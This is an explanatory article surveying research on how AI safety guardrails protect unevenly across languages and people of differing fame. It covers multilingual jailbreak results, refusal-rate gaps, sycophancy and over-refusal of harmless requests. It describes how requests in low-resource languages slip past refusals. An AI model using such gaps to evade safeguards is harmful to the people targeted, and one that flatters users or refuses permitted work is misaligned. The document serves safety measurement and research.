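# Uneven protection by AI safety guardrails across languages, countries and less famous people

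## What are safety guardrails, and when is their protection uneven?

Safety guardrails are measures that stop an AI system from producing harmful content. Developers build some into the model through training, for instance by teaching a chatbot to refuse requests for help with fraud. Other guardrails are filters that check what a user sends and what the model returns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts, calls this layering of independent safeguards defence-in-depth. If one safeguard fails, the others remain in place.

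Guardrails do not protect everyone equally. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request in English may comply with the same request in Swahili. An image generator may refuse to show a president in a compromising scene but agree to show a town councillor in the same one. Election rules that a company wrote for one country may do little for voters in another. Researchers have carefully measured some of these differences, but others are largely assumed, and a few turn out not to exist or to be the reverse of what was expected.

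### The layers between a request and its audience

A request to a commercial system usually meets a filter before it meets the model. In ChatGPT Images 2.5, an image generator, a language model first compares the request with the company's policy and turns away whatever violates it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*. A separate monitoring model then examines the text again, together with any picture the user has uploaded. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for version 2.6.)

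Such a filter needs a written rule and examples to learn from. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, publishes its rules, which grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm at four levels of severity. By default, the filter blocks anything graded "medium" or higher, so it should pass a slur quoted in a research paper ("low") but block text that dehumanises a group ("medium"). Examples are harder to obtain than rules. Microsoft trained and tested these text filters in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. For other languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Bengali, it warns that the quality "might vary" and tells customers to run their own tests.

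If the filter lets a request through, the model itself may still decline. In Google Cloud's image service, a refusing model usually replies with a sentence saying that it can't make unsafe images, whereas a filter returns a code for the reason. Models learn to refuse in safety training, which follows the main training run. For refusal to work in Yoruba, the model has to understand the Yoruba request, and it must either have seen refusals in Yoruba or apply what it learned from refusals in another language. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) traced the problem to a mismatch between the two stages, because models pick up many languages from web text in the main run but developers had concentrated the later safety work on English. The mismatch was still visible two years later in what companies disclosed. *The State of Multilingual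 LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examined 24 top-ranking models that had system reports. Twenty of the models supported a wide range of languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to make a system fail) in more than one language.

A filter then checks the output. For text, this filter needs examples in each language, just as the filter on the request does. For pictures, the language of the request should matter less, because the filter looks at the image. OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT Images 2.5, which used prompts designed to produce violations, show how much protection can depend on blocking. With GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the product's two models, 77.0% of prompts ended in a harmless picture, the safeguards blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% produced a violating picture that would have reached the user.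 For sexual content, only 10.4% ended in a harmless picture and 89.1% were blocked. A group that the blocking layers protect poorly would therefore have little other protection against sexual images. OpenAI reports these results by type of harm, but not by language or by the person in the picture.

Some systems also apply an identity list, which names people whose likeness they will not generate, or will generate only under conditions. This is a separate rule, but systems generally enforce it through their filters. Google Cloud's image service has one "Celebrity" code for prompts and another for finished images, and its video service rejects photorealistic depictions of a "prominent person" unless Google Cloud has put the customer on an allowlist. Microsoft checks image prompts for public figures and, separately, for deceptive pictures of political candidates. An identity rule works only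 if the system can recognise the name or face and somebody has decided who is prominent enough. It can also block harmless requests. On Google's developer forum, a user posting as mkcoder, in *Imagen 3 filter sensitivity*, reported that an older image model had rejected a harmless close-up of "John Smith" in a sharp suit, with the code for celebrities. This is one anecdote, but anyone who shares a name with a famous person could plausibly have the same problem.

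A guardrail can base protection on consent instead of fame. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI blocked its video generator from depicting any real people except users who had opted in. This rule covers a councillor as well as a president, but the system still has to detect that a request concerns a real person, which is easier with a president.

The last layer is moderation by whatever platform hosts the result. Sora was a social app as well as a generator, so OpenAI ran this layer too: users could report videos, automated systems and human reviewers looked for patterns of abuse, and the company removed content and penalised accounts. It gave a sensible reason for having the layer at all, which is that some misuse only becomes apparent in context. But moderation after the fact needs someone to file a report and a reviewer who can follow the language and the local politics.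 It also stops at the platform's edge. (OpenAI closed the Sora app in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.)

### Whom a guardrail protects

Deng and colleagues distinguished two situations that call for different protection. In the first, a person asks a question in their own language and gets harmful content without trying to bypass the guardrails. In their example, the 2023 version of ChatGPT responded safely in English and Chinese to a question about hiding self-harm from others, but tended to give unsafe answers in Thai and Swahili. The user is the person at risk in this situation. In the second, the user wants the harmful output, and it harms other people, such as the targets of a scam or voters who read an invented story about a candidate.

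A person shown in a fake picture may never have used the system, and she has no say in how anyone words the request. Her protection depends on whether the safeguards detect that she is real and has not agreed to the picture.

Gaps between languages mostly affect users and third parties, while gaps by fame mostly affect the people depicted. These categories can overlap. A fake video of a candidate wrongs the candidate and misleads voters, and a prompt about a famous person might get past a text filter because of the language it is in. Poor protection in a language such as Javanese also affects people who don't speak it because, as Deng and colleagues pointed out, anyone can use translation services.

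### High-, medium- and low-resource languages

Studies of language gaps sort languages by how much digital text exists in them. They usually measure this with data from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the web since 2008 and crawls about two billion pages roughly once a month. Developers rarely publish the language mix of their training data, but many use text from this archive. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl found that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 had trained on filtered versions of it. Common Crawl calculates each language's share by using software that can identify 160 languages to detect the main language of each HTML page.

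Deng and colleagues used three tiers based on these shares in safety testing, and later researchers have largely kept the cut-offs. The examples below come from the 23 languages tested in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026).

| Tier | Share of Common Crawl | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource | above 1% | English, German, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese |
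| Medium-resource | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hindi, Persian |
| Low-resource | below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba |

The tiers reflect how many web pages are in a language, not how many people speak it. Deng and colleagues classed Bengali as low-resource while noting that it has 285 million native speakers. A language's tier can also change. Bengali had risen to the medium tier in the newer crawl that Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) used for their list of 31 languages in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*. And a language's share of the archive is only a proxy for its share of a given model's training data. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Qwen3, a model from a Chinese lab, was trained on much more Chinese than the archive would suggest.

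Not all studies use this measure. *The Language Barrier* (2024) sorted languages by the linguistic resources available for them in general, and *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) cautions that resource status has several dimensions. Because definitions differ, two studies of "low-resource languages" may have no language in common.

### Coverage gaps and how to count them

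A coverage gap is a difference in protection between groups when the harmful request is otherwise the same. If the Swahili questions in a test are more harmful than the English ones, a higher failure rate in Swahili may reflect only the questions. Researchers therefore use matched tests, in which requests differ in a single feature. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 English prompts into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a sample of the translations. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals in English and Somali, with a native speaker spot-checking the automated judge. To test the effect of fame, researchers can keep the wording of an image request fixed and change only the name.

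Translated tests may not match the originals perfectly, and they can miss harms that exist in only one of the languages. Yong and colleagues give the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia can be an insult for people of Asian descent who have supposedly taken on Western ways. A test set first written in English will probably not include this insult.

The simplest measure is the unsafe-response rate, the share of harmful requests that a system answers in a harmful way. This rate can be badly misleading on its own. Suppose a company tests a chatbot in English and three candidate Yoruba versions, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in each test.

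| Invented system | Harmful requests: refusals | Harmful requests: unsafe answers | Harmful requests: unusable replies | Harmless requests: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 95 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Yoruba, version A | 45 | 50 | 5 | 5 |
| Yoruba, version B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Yoruba, version C | 30 | 10 | 60 | 5 |

Version B has the best unsafe-response rate in the table, better than English. It achieves this by refusing everything, and a Yoruba speaker who wants help with a job application gets nothing from it. This is over-blocking, the refusal or removal of harmless content, at its most extreme. The refusal rate thus has to come in two parts, one for harmful requests and one for harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues subtract the second from the first and call the result refusal selectivity:

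selectivity = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

English scores 91 points, version A 40 and version B zero. Real systems seem closer to version A than to version B. Aziz and colleagues found that three small models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but 43.9% in low-resource ones, where they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests.

Version C is harder to spot. Its unsafe-response rate is only 10%, but mostly because it cannot produce a usable answer. *The Language Barrier* dealt with this early on by reporting both how often a model followed a request at all and how often it caused harm, and Deng and colleagues kept a separate "invalid" category for irrelevant or incoherent replies. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows how, without such a category, a lower harm rate can be mistaken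 for better protection. In four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages. But when the researchers audited 200 of the non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi, they classed only 40.0% as real refusals and 51.5% as deflection over language or failure to produce proper text. This kind of safety could well disappear as the model gets better at the language.

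For at least some products, companies measure both how often safeguards miss unsafe content and how often they block harmless content. For Sora 2, OpenAI reported that its safeguards caught 99.7% of unsafe self-harm videos and wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless ones.

The method used to combine scores from many languages into one can change which system ranks higher. Yong and colleagues re-examined an older comparison of models in ten languages. ChatGPT had the highest average harmlessness score, 85.6 against 82.2 for Google's PaLM-2. But ChatGPT scored only 62.6 in Bengali, its worst language, while PaLM-2 scored at least 70.1 in every language, so ChatGPT's higher average was a poor guide to how well it protected Bengali speakers.

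### Weak guardrails, wrong answers and greater exposure

If someone asks a chatbot for a fake official notice that moves polling day, and it writes one, a guardrail has failed. If a voter asks the same chatbot in Hausa when the polls close, and it gives the wrong time, the error is usually called a hallucination, meaning false information that a model presents as fact. The error may keep her from voting, but it is not in itself a guardrail failure, because the request was harmless and the system tried to help. The remedy is better information, which training the model to refuse more harmful requests would not supply. The two errors are easy to confuse because they can mislead the same voters and may well cluster in the same languages. Company policy can also shift the boundary between them. If a developer has promised to send all voting questions to the election authority, even a correct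 answer from the chatbot is a lapse.

Exposure is a matter of how often people try. For any group, roughly,

harmful outputs = number of attempts × share of attempts that succeed

If an image generator lets through 2% of abusive requests about each of two politicians, there is no coverage gap between them. But if one attracts 10,000 such requests and the other 50, the first ends up with 200 abusive images and the second with one. A count of the fake images in circulation therefore cannot show that a guardrail protects one person less well than another. The count depends on the number of attempts as well as the failure rate, and it includes images from tools that have no guardrails. Only a matched test isolates the failure rate. One could still argue that the first politician needs stronger protection, and that equal failure rates are the wrong goal for people who face very unequal numbers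 of attacks. But this is an argument about what guardrails should achieve.

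## How much does the language of a request change what a model refuses?

Early tests of commercial chatbots found large differences between languages. In 2023, GPT-4 would often answer a harmful request in a low-resource language after refusing it in English, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026). The problem also affected people who were not trying to bypass the guardrails. Deng and colleagues sent ChatGPT and GPT-4 the questions in their test set, MultiJail, without added instructions. Of the 315 prompts, 15 came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and the rest from red-teaming conversations that Anthropic had published.

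| Language of the question | ChatGPT, unsafe answers | GPT-4, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese (high-resource) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Arabic, Korean, Thai (medium-resource) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Bengali, Swahili, Javanese (low-resource) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

ChatGPT did worst in Bengali, where 28.25% of its answers were unsafe. Deng and colleagues then trained it further on 500 pairs of questions and answers in ten languages, nearly all of which the model had written or translated itself. Its average rate of unsafe responses outside English fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. In further trials, the model became less useful on general tests as the share of safety examples rose. OpenAI has long since replaced both of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to what a user would meet today.

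### Separating the model, the language and the prompt

In May 2026, Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford published *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, which tested 16 newer models on MultiJail. The models came from five families that the team classes as closed: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. Most were small or fast versions, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The team ran each model at up to four randomness settings, making 61 configurations, and gave each configuration every prompt ten times in each of ten languages. GPT-5.2 graded the roughly 1.9 million answers from 5 (a clear refusal) to 1 (step-by-step help), and the team counted a 4 or 5 as safe.

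An unsafe-response rate mixes several causes. A bad answer in Swahili could come from a model that is careless in every language, from a general weakness in Swahili, or from one prompt that goes wrong in Swahili. To separate these, Zhang and colleagues used item response theory, a set of statistical methods that examiners use to tell the ability of a candidate apart from the difficulty of a question. Here the candidate is a model configuration, and a safe answer counts as a correct one:

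P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

| Symbol | Meaning | Differs by |
|---|---|---|
| θ | How safe the configuration is in general | configuration |
| δ | How much safer (or, if negative, less safe) it is in this language than in English | configuration and language |
| β | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English | prompt |
| γ | How much harder the language makes prompts in general | language |
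| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond all of the above | prompt and language |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer configurations from less safe ones | prompt |

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns 0 into 0.5. δ, γ and τ are all zero for English, which is the baseline.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has θ = 2.0 and a prompt has β = 0.5 and α = 1.5. In English the square bracket is 1.5. Multiplying by α gives 2.25, which σ converts to a 90% chance of a safe answer. For Swahili, let δ = −0.2 and γ = 0.1. If the prompt has no gap of its own (τ = 0), the bracket falls to 1.2 and the chance of a safe answer to 86%. If τ is 1.2, the bracket is zero and the chance is 50%. The general effect of the language therefore lowers the chance by about five percentage points, and the prompt's own gap lowers it by another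 36. In the real data the median size of τ was 0.46, so 1.2 would be a large gap, though the largest was 8.56.

If Swahili prompts generally draw worse answers, the equation could fit the data with either a high γ or a high τ on every prompt. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues picked 40 "anchor" prompts that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that most values of τ are close to zero. Their method of choosing anchors, which they describe as a heuristic, usually worked well in their simulations, but it did worse than random choice when half the prompts had gaps all in the same direction.

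### Models that did worst in English

The 2023 pattern held for only some of the models. In 22 of the 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe-response rate of all ten languages. This result comes from the raw rates, so it does not depend on the choice of anchors.

| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate across all languages | Configurations that did worst in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
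| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |

GPT and Claude models tended to be safer in English, and GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Grok, by contrast, was less safe in English, where 22.0% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 12.3% in Bengali. Most of this difference came from the versions of Grok that answer without reasoning first (35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali). The difference was much smaller for the reasoning versions (10.0% and 6.8%).

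"22 of 61" overstates how widespread the reversal is, because different settings of one model are nearly repeats of each other. Six of the 16 models did worst in English, and four of those six were Grok models. DeepSeek's overall rate was only about 3%, so doing worst in English was probably a much smaller problem for it than for Grok.

A model might look safe in Javanese only because it could not read the language, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok had understood the questions. They used another model to classify Grok's answers, and 2.2% of those in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali showed signs of incomprehension. Leaving these out hardly changed the result. English was still the worst of the four languages checked, at 22.3%, followed by Javanese at 16.1%. The team also read 300 prompts and answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English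 where the same model had briefly refused in a low-resource language. These checks are good evidence that Grok's reversal was real.

It is less clear how far the reversal depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 53 of the configurations on a second set of prompts, XSafety. Again 22 did worst in English, but eight GPT configurations had joined the group and eight Grok ones had left it. They reasonably take this as a sign that the reversal is not specific to MultiJail, but it also means that a model's worst language can change with the test. They do not identify the mechanism, though they suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety.

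### Mistranslation and physical harm

Translation errors explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but they accounted for some of its most extreme values. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rated 945 of MultiJail's translated prompts, judged 40 poor or unintelligible, and found noticeable problems in another 66. The Bengali translations turned a question about how to "hot-wire" a car into one about how to warm it up, and a question about drugging someone's drink into one about drinking it. A model that helps with the Bengali version may be answering a harmless question, but the test can still record a safety failure.

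The prompts with the largest gaps were often about theft, weapons and other physical harms. Zhang and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that language models represent physical concepts less consistently across languages than abstract ones. Their figures support this only modestly. Among the 100 largest gaps, theft had the highest average (4.02, over 18 entries), but at least eight of those entries are the hot-wiring question in different languages. Without these eight, the average for theft drops to about 2.1, close to discrimination at 2.17. Weapons are somewhat higher at 2.70, but so is fraud, a non-physical harm, at 2.78.

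Some gaps between languages remain even when the translation is excellent. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme gaps and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. One was a request for a person's US Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Because the sample was so small, the team treats culture as only a plausible contributor.

### African languages and larger models

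Swahili is the only language from sub-Saharan Africa in MultiJail. For West Africa, the most dramatic figures come from Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, but 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, which has about two million speakers. Faruna expresses the loss as a share of the refusals in English:

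loss of refusal = 1 − (refusal rate in the language ÷ refusal rate in English)

By this formula Igala scores about 0.61. (The 0.55 that Faruna reports is the plain difference between the two rates.)

The test itself may have produced much of this loss. The English requests were blunt, while those in the other languages were placed in cultural or historical settings, so the requests differed in more than language. Faruna's software detected refusals mainly by English phrases such as "I cannot", so it would tend to miss a refusal written in Igala. Both flaws make the gap look bigger. Each language also had only 14 requests, so a single answer changes its refusal rate by about seven percentage points.

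In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and more careful test in seven African languages, with native speakers correcting the translations. They sorted answers into harmful ones, refusals and "deflections" (off-target replies that neither help nor refuse). They also tested some companies' larger models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, whereas Zhang and colleagues had mostly used small ones. The results below are for plain requests, and the African figures are averages over six languages.

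| Model | Harmful: English | Harmful: African | Refused: English | Refused: African | Off-target: English | Off-target: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.5% | 23.5% | 79.0% | 60.7% | 4.5% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 17.9% | 11.6% | 78.7% | 78.1% | 3.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
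| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 83.2% | 63.4% | 7.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of all 16 models tested | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, the share of harmful answers hardly rose. Refusals fell by 15 points, but off-target replies rose by nearly as much. Other tests had similar results. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) found that models often failed to help with unsafe requests in ten African languages because their language skills were inadequate, without properly refusing. In *SomaliBench Eval*, most of the Somali output from three of the four open models was too incoherent or irrelevant to score.

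Grok's results in Amharic suggest that a model can give more harmful answers as it improves because fewer of its replies are off-target. On prompts written for African settings, off-target replies fell from about 50% in Grok 3 to 27% in Grok 4.3, while harmful answers rose from 13.1% to 18.4%. In most other cases, the newer generation gave fewer of both, as GPT-5.2 did compared with GPT-4o.

Akinode and colleagues also confirm part of the English reversal. Grok 4.3 again gave more harmful answers in English, and so did its predecessor, Grok 4 (23.1% against 9.0%). The pattern did not hold for DeepSeek, whose newer model was clearly less safe in the African languages, though the languages and prompts also differed.

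A lower refusal rate in another language can be an improvement if the model refuses too many harmless requests in English. TukaBench includes harmless prompts that closely resemble its harmful ones, such as a request for legitimate ways to do well in an online exam. GPT-5.2 refused 72% of these harmless prompts in English and an average of 59% in six African languages. Comparing these rates with the refusal rates for the directly translated harmful prompts shows how selective each model's refusals are.

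| Model | Selectivity in English | Selectivity in six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 points | 35 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 27 points | 34 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48 points | 48 points |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 52 points | 32 points |

By this measure, GPT-4o and DeepSeek 3.2 were much worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones in the African languages, whereas Claude Opus 4.8 did equally well and GPT-5.2 slightly better. The high refusal rates on harmless prompts come from borderline questions, and models refuse everyday questions less often. *HealMed* (2026) counted refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2.0% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English, while GPT-5.4 refused about two of 3,600 questions and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

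### Agreement with harmful opinions

Some people do not ask for anything dangerous but state a harmful or false opinion and look for agreement. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its users whether or not they are right. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in 38 languages with six open models of 7 to 24 billion parameters. For each of 33 topics they prepared 150 prompts, each with two ready-made replies, one that agreed and one that disagreed or refused. The models wrote nothing. The team instead calculated how probable each reply was according to the model:

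score of a reply = (1/N) × sum of log P(token, given the prompt and the tokens before it)

N is the number of tokens in the reply, where tokens are the pieces of words that a model works with. Dividing by N keeps a long reply from scoring lower just because of its length. The higher-scoring reply counts as the model's preference.

Mistral 7B preferred the agreeing reply in 28.0% of cases in high-resource languages, 52.8% in low-resource ones, and 57.2% in five languages that hardly appear in this kind of training, such as Khmer and Lao. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose less, from 24.1% to 31.5% and then 35.2%. Sarvam-M, which was built with Indian languages in mind, had nearly the same rate in the first two groups (20.5% and 19.5%) but a rate of 56.8% in the third. This suggests that training for particular languages can close the gap in those languages but does little for others. Dangerous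 topics received no extra protection. Between the first and third groups, Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of sycophancy rose by 18.2 points on neutral topics and by 19.8 points on topics such as illegal activities.

Shah and colleagues chose this method so that poor writing would not be mistaken for poor judgement, but it does not fully solve the problem. A model that could not read a language at all would presumably choose the agreeing reply about half the time, so a rate of 57% may reflect confusion more than agreement. Guessing is a less convincing explanation for the rates above 70% that several models reached on safety-critical topics in languages like Khmer and Lao. The method needs detailed probabilities that closed models do not provide, so these results cannot be extended to commercial chatbots.

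### Why the results differ

The effect of language depends heavily on the model. Aziz and colleagues found that refusals of harmful requests roughly halved in low-resource languages, but they tested small open models, whose results don't reliably predict how a large commercial model will behave. Closed models are not always more consistent across languages than open ones. In TukaBench, the two steepest falls in refusals were in closed models, GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, while the open Gemma 3 27B refused more in the African languages than in English (75.5% against 64.8%). Size and generation seem to matter more. Claude Opus 4.8, a much larger model from the same family as Haiku, refused at almost the same rate in English and the African languages.

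"Low-resource" also covers very different languages. DeepSeek 3.2 failed to refuse 12% of TukaBench's directly translated harmful requests in Swahili and 47% in Yoruba. A study that uses Swahili, Bengali and Javanese as its low-resource languages will probably find smaller gaps than one that uses Yoruba or Igala.

The choice of prompts can reverse the gap between languages. On directly translated prompts, Claude Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers 2.0% of the time in English and 4.4% in seven African languages. On prompts written for African settings, the rates were 19.8% in English and 12.2% in the African languages. One possible reason is that Akinode and colleagues drafted the second set in English and dropped the prompts that GPT-5.2 readily refused. This left prompts that were harder to refuse in English, which may have raised the English rate.

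Local detail matters even when the language stays the same. When the team adapted a standard set of English prompts to African settings, still in English, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were harmful rose from 3% to 23%. Translating the original prompts into African languages raised it only to 15%. The adapted prompts are not exact equivalents of the originals, but the comparison suggests that tests that only translate existing prompts miss many harmful answers.

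Most of these studies use a model to judge the answers. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, two human evaluators agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe in 93% and 97% of cases, though in most languages they had to read the answers through Google Translate. Akinode and colleagues hired native speakers, and their automated judge matched the human majority on only 65% of answers, ranging from 57% in Amharic to 80% in Swahili. They used three labels, which makes agreement harder to reach. For five models, the native speakers labelled 32.7% of a sample of answers harmful, whereas the judge's average for the same models on the full test was about 18%. If the sample was representative, the judge missed many harmful answers. Nobody rated the English answers in the same way, so it is unclear how much this changes the gap between languages.

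### Current frontier models

For the five strongest models tested (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8), the share of harmful answers in African languages was within about six percentage points of the share in English, and for two it was lower. The threefold gap of 2023 therefore describes large commercial models poorly, at least for plain requests scored by an automated judge. It may still fit some smaller models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Models also refuse less reliably than their harmful-answer rates suggest. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost no harmful answers in English or African languages, but 44% of its replies in African languages were off-target.

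None of these studies covers the stronger models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since. The studies also don't show what happens in long conversations, or in finished products whose filters may catch what the model lets through. Zhang and colleagues point out that no existing test set has prompts that are both written by native speakers in each language and matched across languages. The languages with the least text are almost entirely missing. Akinode and colleagues left out the least-resourced African languages because they needed translators and annotators they could reliably recruit, and warn that their results may understate the problems in those languages.

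## Why would a model refuse in one language and answer in another?

The gap seems to open during safety training. *The Language Barrier* compared versions of one model, Llama 2 7B, on harmful requests in five high-resource and five low-resource languages. Before any safety training, the rate of harmful answers was nearly the same in both groups. Every kind of safety training then helped the high-resource languages more.

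| Version of Llama 2 7B | Harmful answers, high-resource | Harmful answers, low-resource |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| Fine-tuned on safety examples in all the languages | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| Then trained further with a reward model | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

These rates leave out irrelevant replies, which matters most in the last row. Meta's version gave relevant replies to 90.8% of requests in the high-resource languages but 36.8% in the low-resource ones, so the 57.0% rate covers only about a third of its replies in those languages.

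One cause is that most safety examples are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. But this cannot be the whole cause, because *The Language Barrier* translated its safety examples so that every language had the same amount, and the gap still appeared. The paper suggests that the gap may come from the main training run, in which the model sees too little text in some languages to learn them well. The *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026) found a related pattern in general ability, with models tending to perform better in African languages with more data.

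The direct test gave this idea only weak support. The team repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on multilingual text. Harmful answers fell by 2.4 points in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. A shortage of text also cannot explain why some models, such as several versions of Grok, did worst in English.

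### How well reward models judge other languages

Developers often continue safety training with a reward model, a separate model that scores a chatbot's answers. They train it on pairs of answers to the same request, for example a refusal and a harmful reply, with the better one marked. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, R, so that

chance of preferring A to B = σ(R(A) − R(B))

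is high when A is the better answer. (σ again converts a number into a probability.) The chatbot then writes answers of its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A reward model that picks the better answer in only half of all Hausa pairs is no better than a coin toss. It pushes the chatbot towards harmful answers as often as towards refusals.

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* that this is the main reason for the language gap. Their position paper for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, reports that reward models are 63–66% accurate in high-resource languages and 49–50% accurate in low-resource ones, "regardless of model scale". They conclude that safety training after the main training run cannot make up for what the model failed to learn earlier.

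The paper cites two sources for these figures, but only one supports the claim about low-resource languages. *The Language Barrier* measured 49.4% and 49.9% with two versions of a single reward model, built on Llama 2 and trained on machine-translated data, so its results are not evidence about scale. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested about two dozen reward models in 23 languages. Average accuracy ranged from 62.8% in Arabic to 68.7% in Portuguese, well above chance. The languages included Hindi and Persian but none as poorly resourced as Hausa or Igbo, so the study doesn't show how accurate reward models are in languages like those.

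The choice of reward model matters a great deal. GPT-4 Turbo, which can act as a reward model when asked to compare answers, scored between 81.9% (Persian) and 85.2% (French). Tülu 2 13B, a smaller open model, scored 73.6% in German and 57.5% in Persian. These figures cover chat and reasoning as well as safety. On safety alone, the ten best models scored about six points lower on average in other languages than in English.

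*MM-Eval* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models and AI judges were significantly less accurate on safety in low-resource languages. In a separate test with reading exercises in 122 languages, good answers tended to get lower scores in low-resource languages and bad answers higher ones, which leaves a smaller difference for training to use. On safety questions across ten languages, the best reward model picked the safe answer 81.7% of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 37.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 Turbo 7.8%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so these two judges were systematically favoring the harmful answer, presumably because it looked more helpful.

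Other evidence is more encouraging. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) found that reward models trained on English data scored higher on average in other languages than models trained on data in those languages. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, object that such evidence comes from languages with moderate to high resources. *CroCo* (2026) reports that two newer reward models beat the earlier ones on the test by Gureja and colleagues.

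Reward models do seem to judge text in low-resource languages less well, but the finding of chance-level accuracy comes from one small reward model from 2024. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figures come mainly from *The Language Barrier* and need replication. However, they also cite that paper for a claim about what GPT-5 writes in Javanese, although it tested GPT-4 and predates GPT-5. A bad reward model also can't be the only problem, because Llama 2's gap was already there after fine-tuning, which used no reward model.

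### Two explanations for a missing refusal

A model might refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in Khmer for one of two reasons. It may not recognise the Khmer request as harmful, meaning that its internal activity is much the same for harmful and harmless requests in that language. Or the activity may differ, but not in a way that leads to a refusal. The model behaves the same way in both cases, but the repairs are different. In the first case it needs to learn more Khmer, while in the second it may only need an adjustment.

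*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) supports the first explanation. It found that the internal signal for refusal was similar across languages, but that models often separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English.

Aziz and colleagues argued for the second explanation in June 2026. They tested three open models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language, nearly all machine-translated from English.

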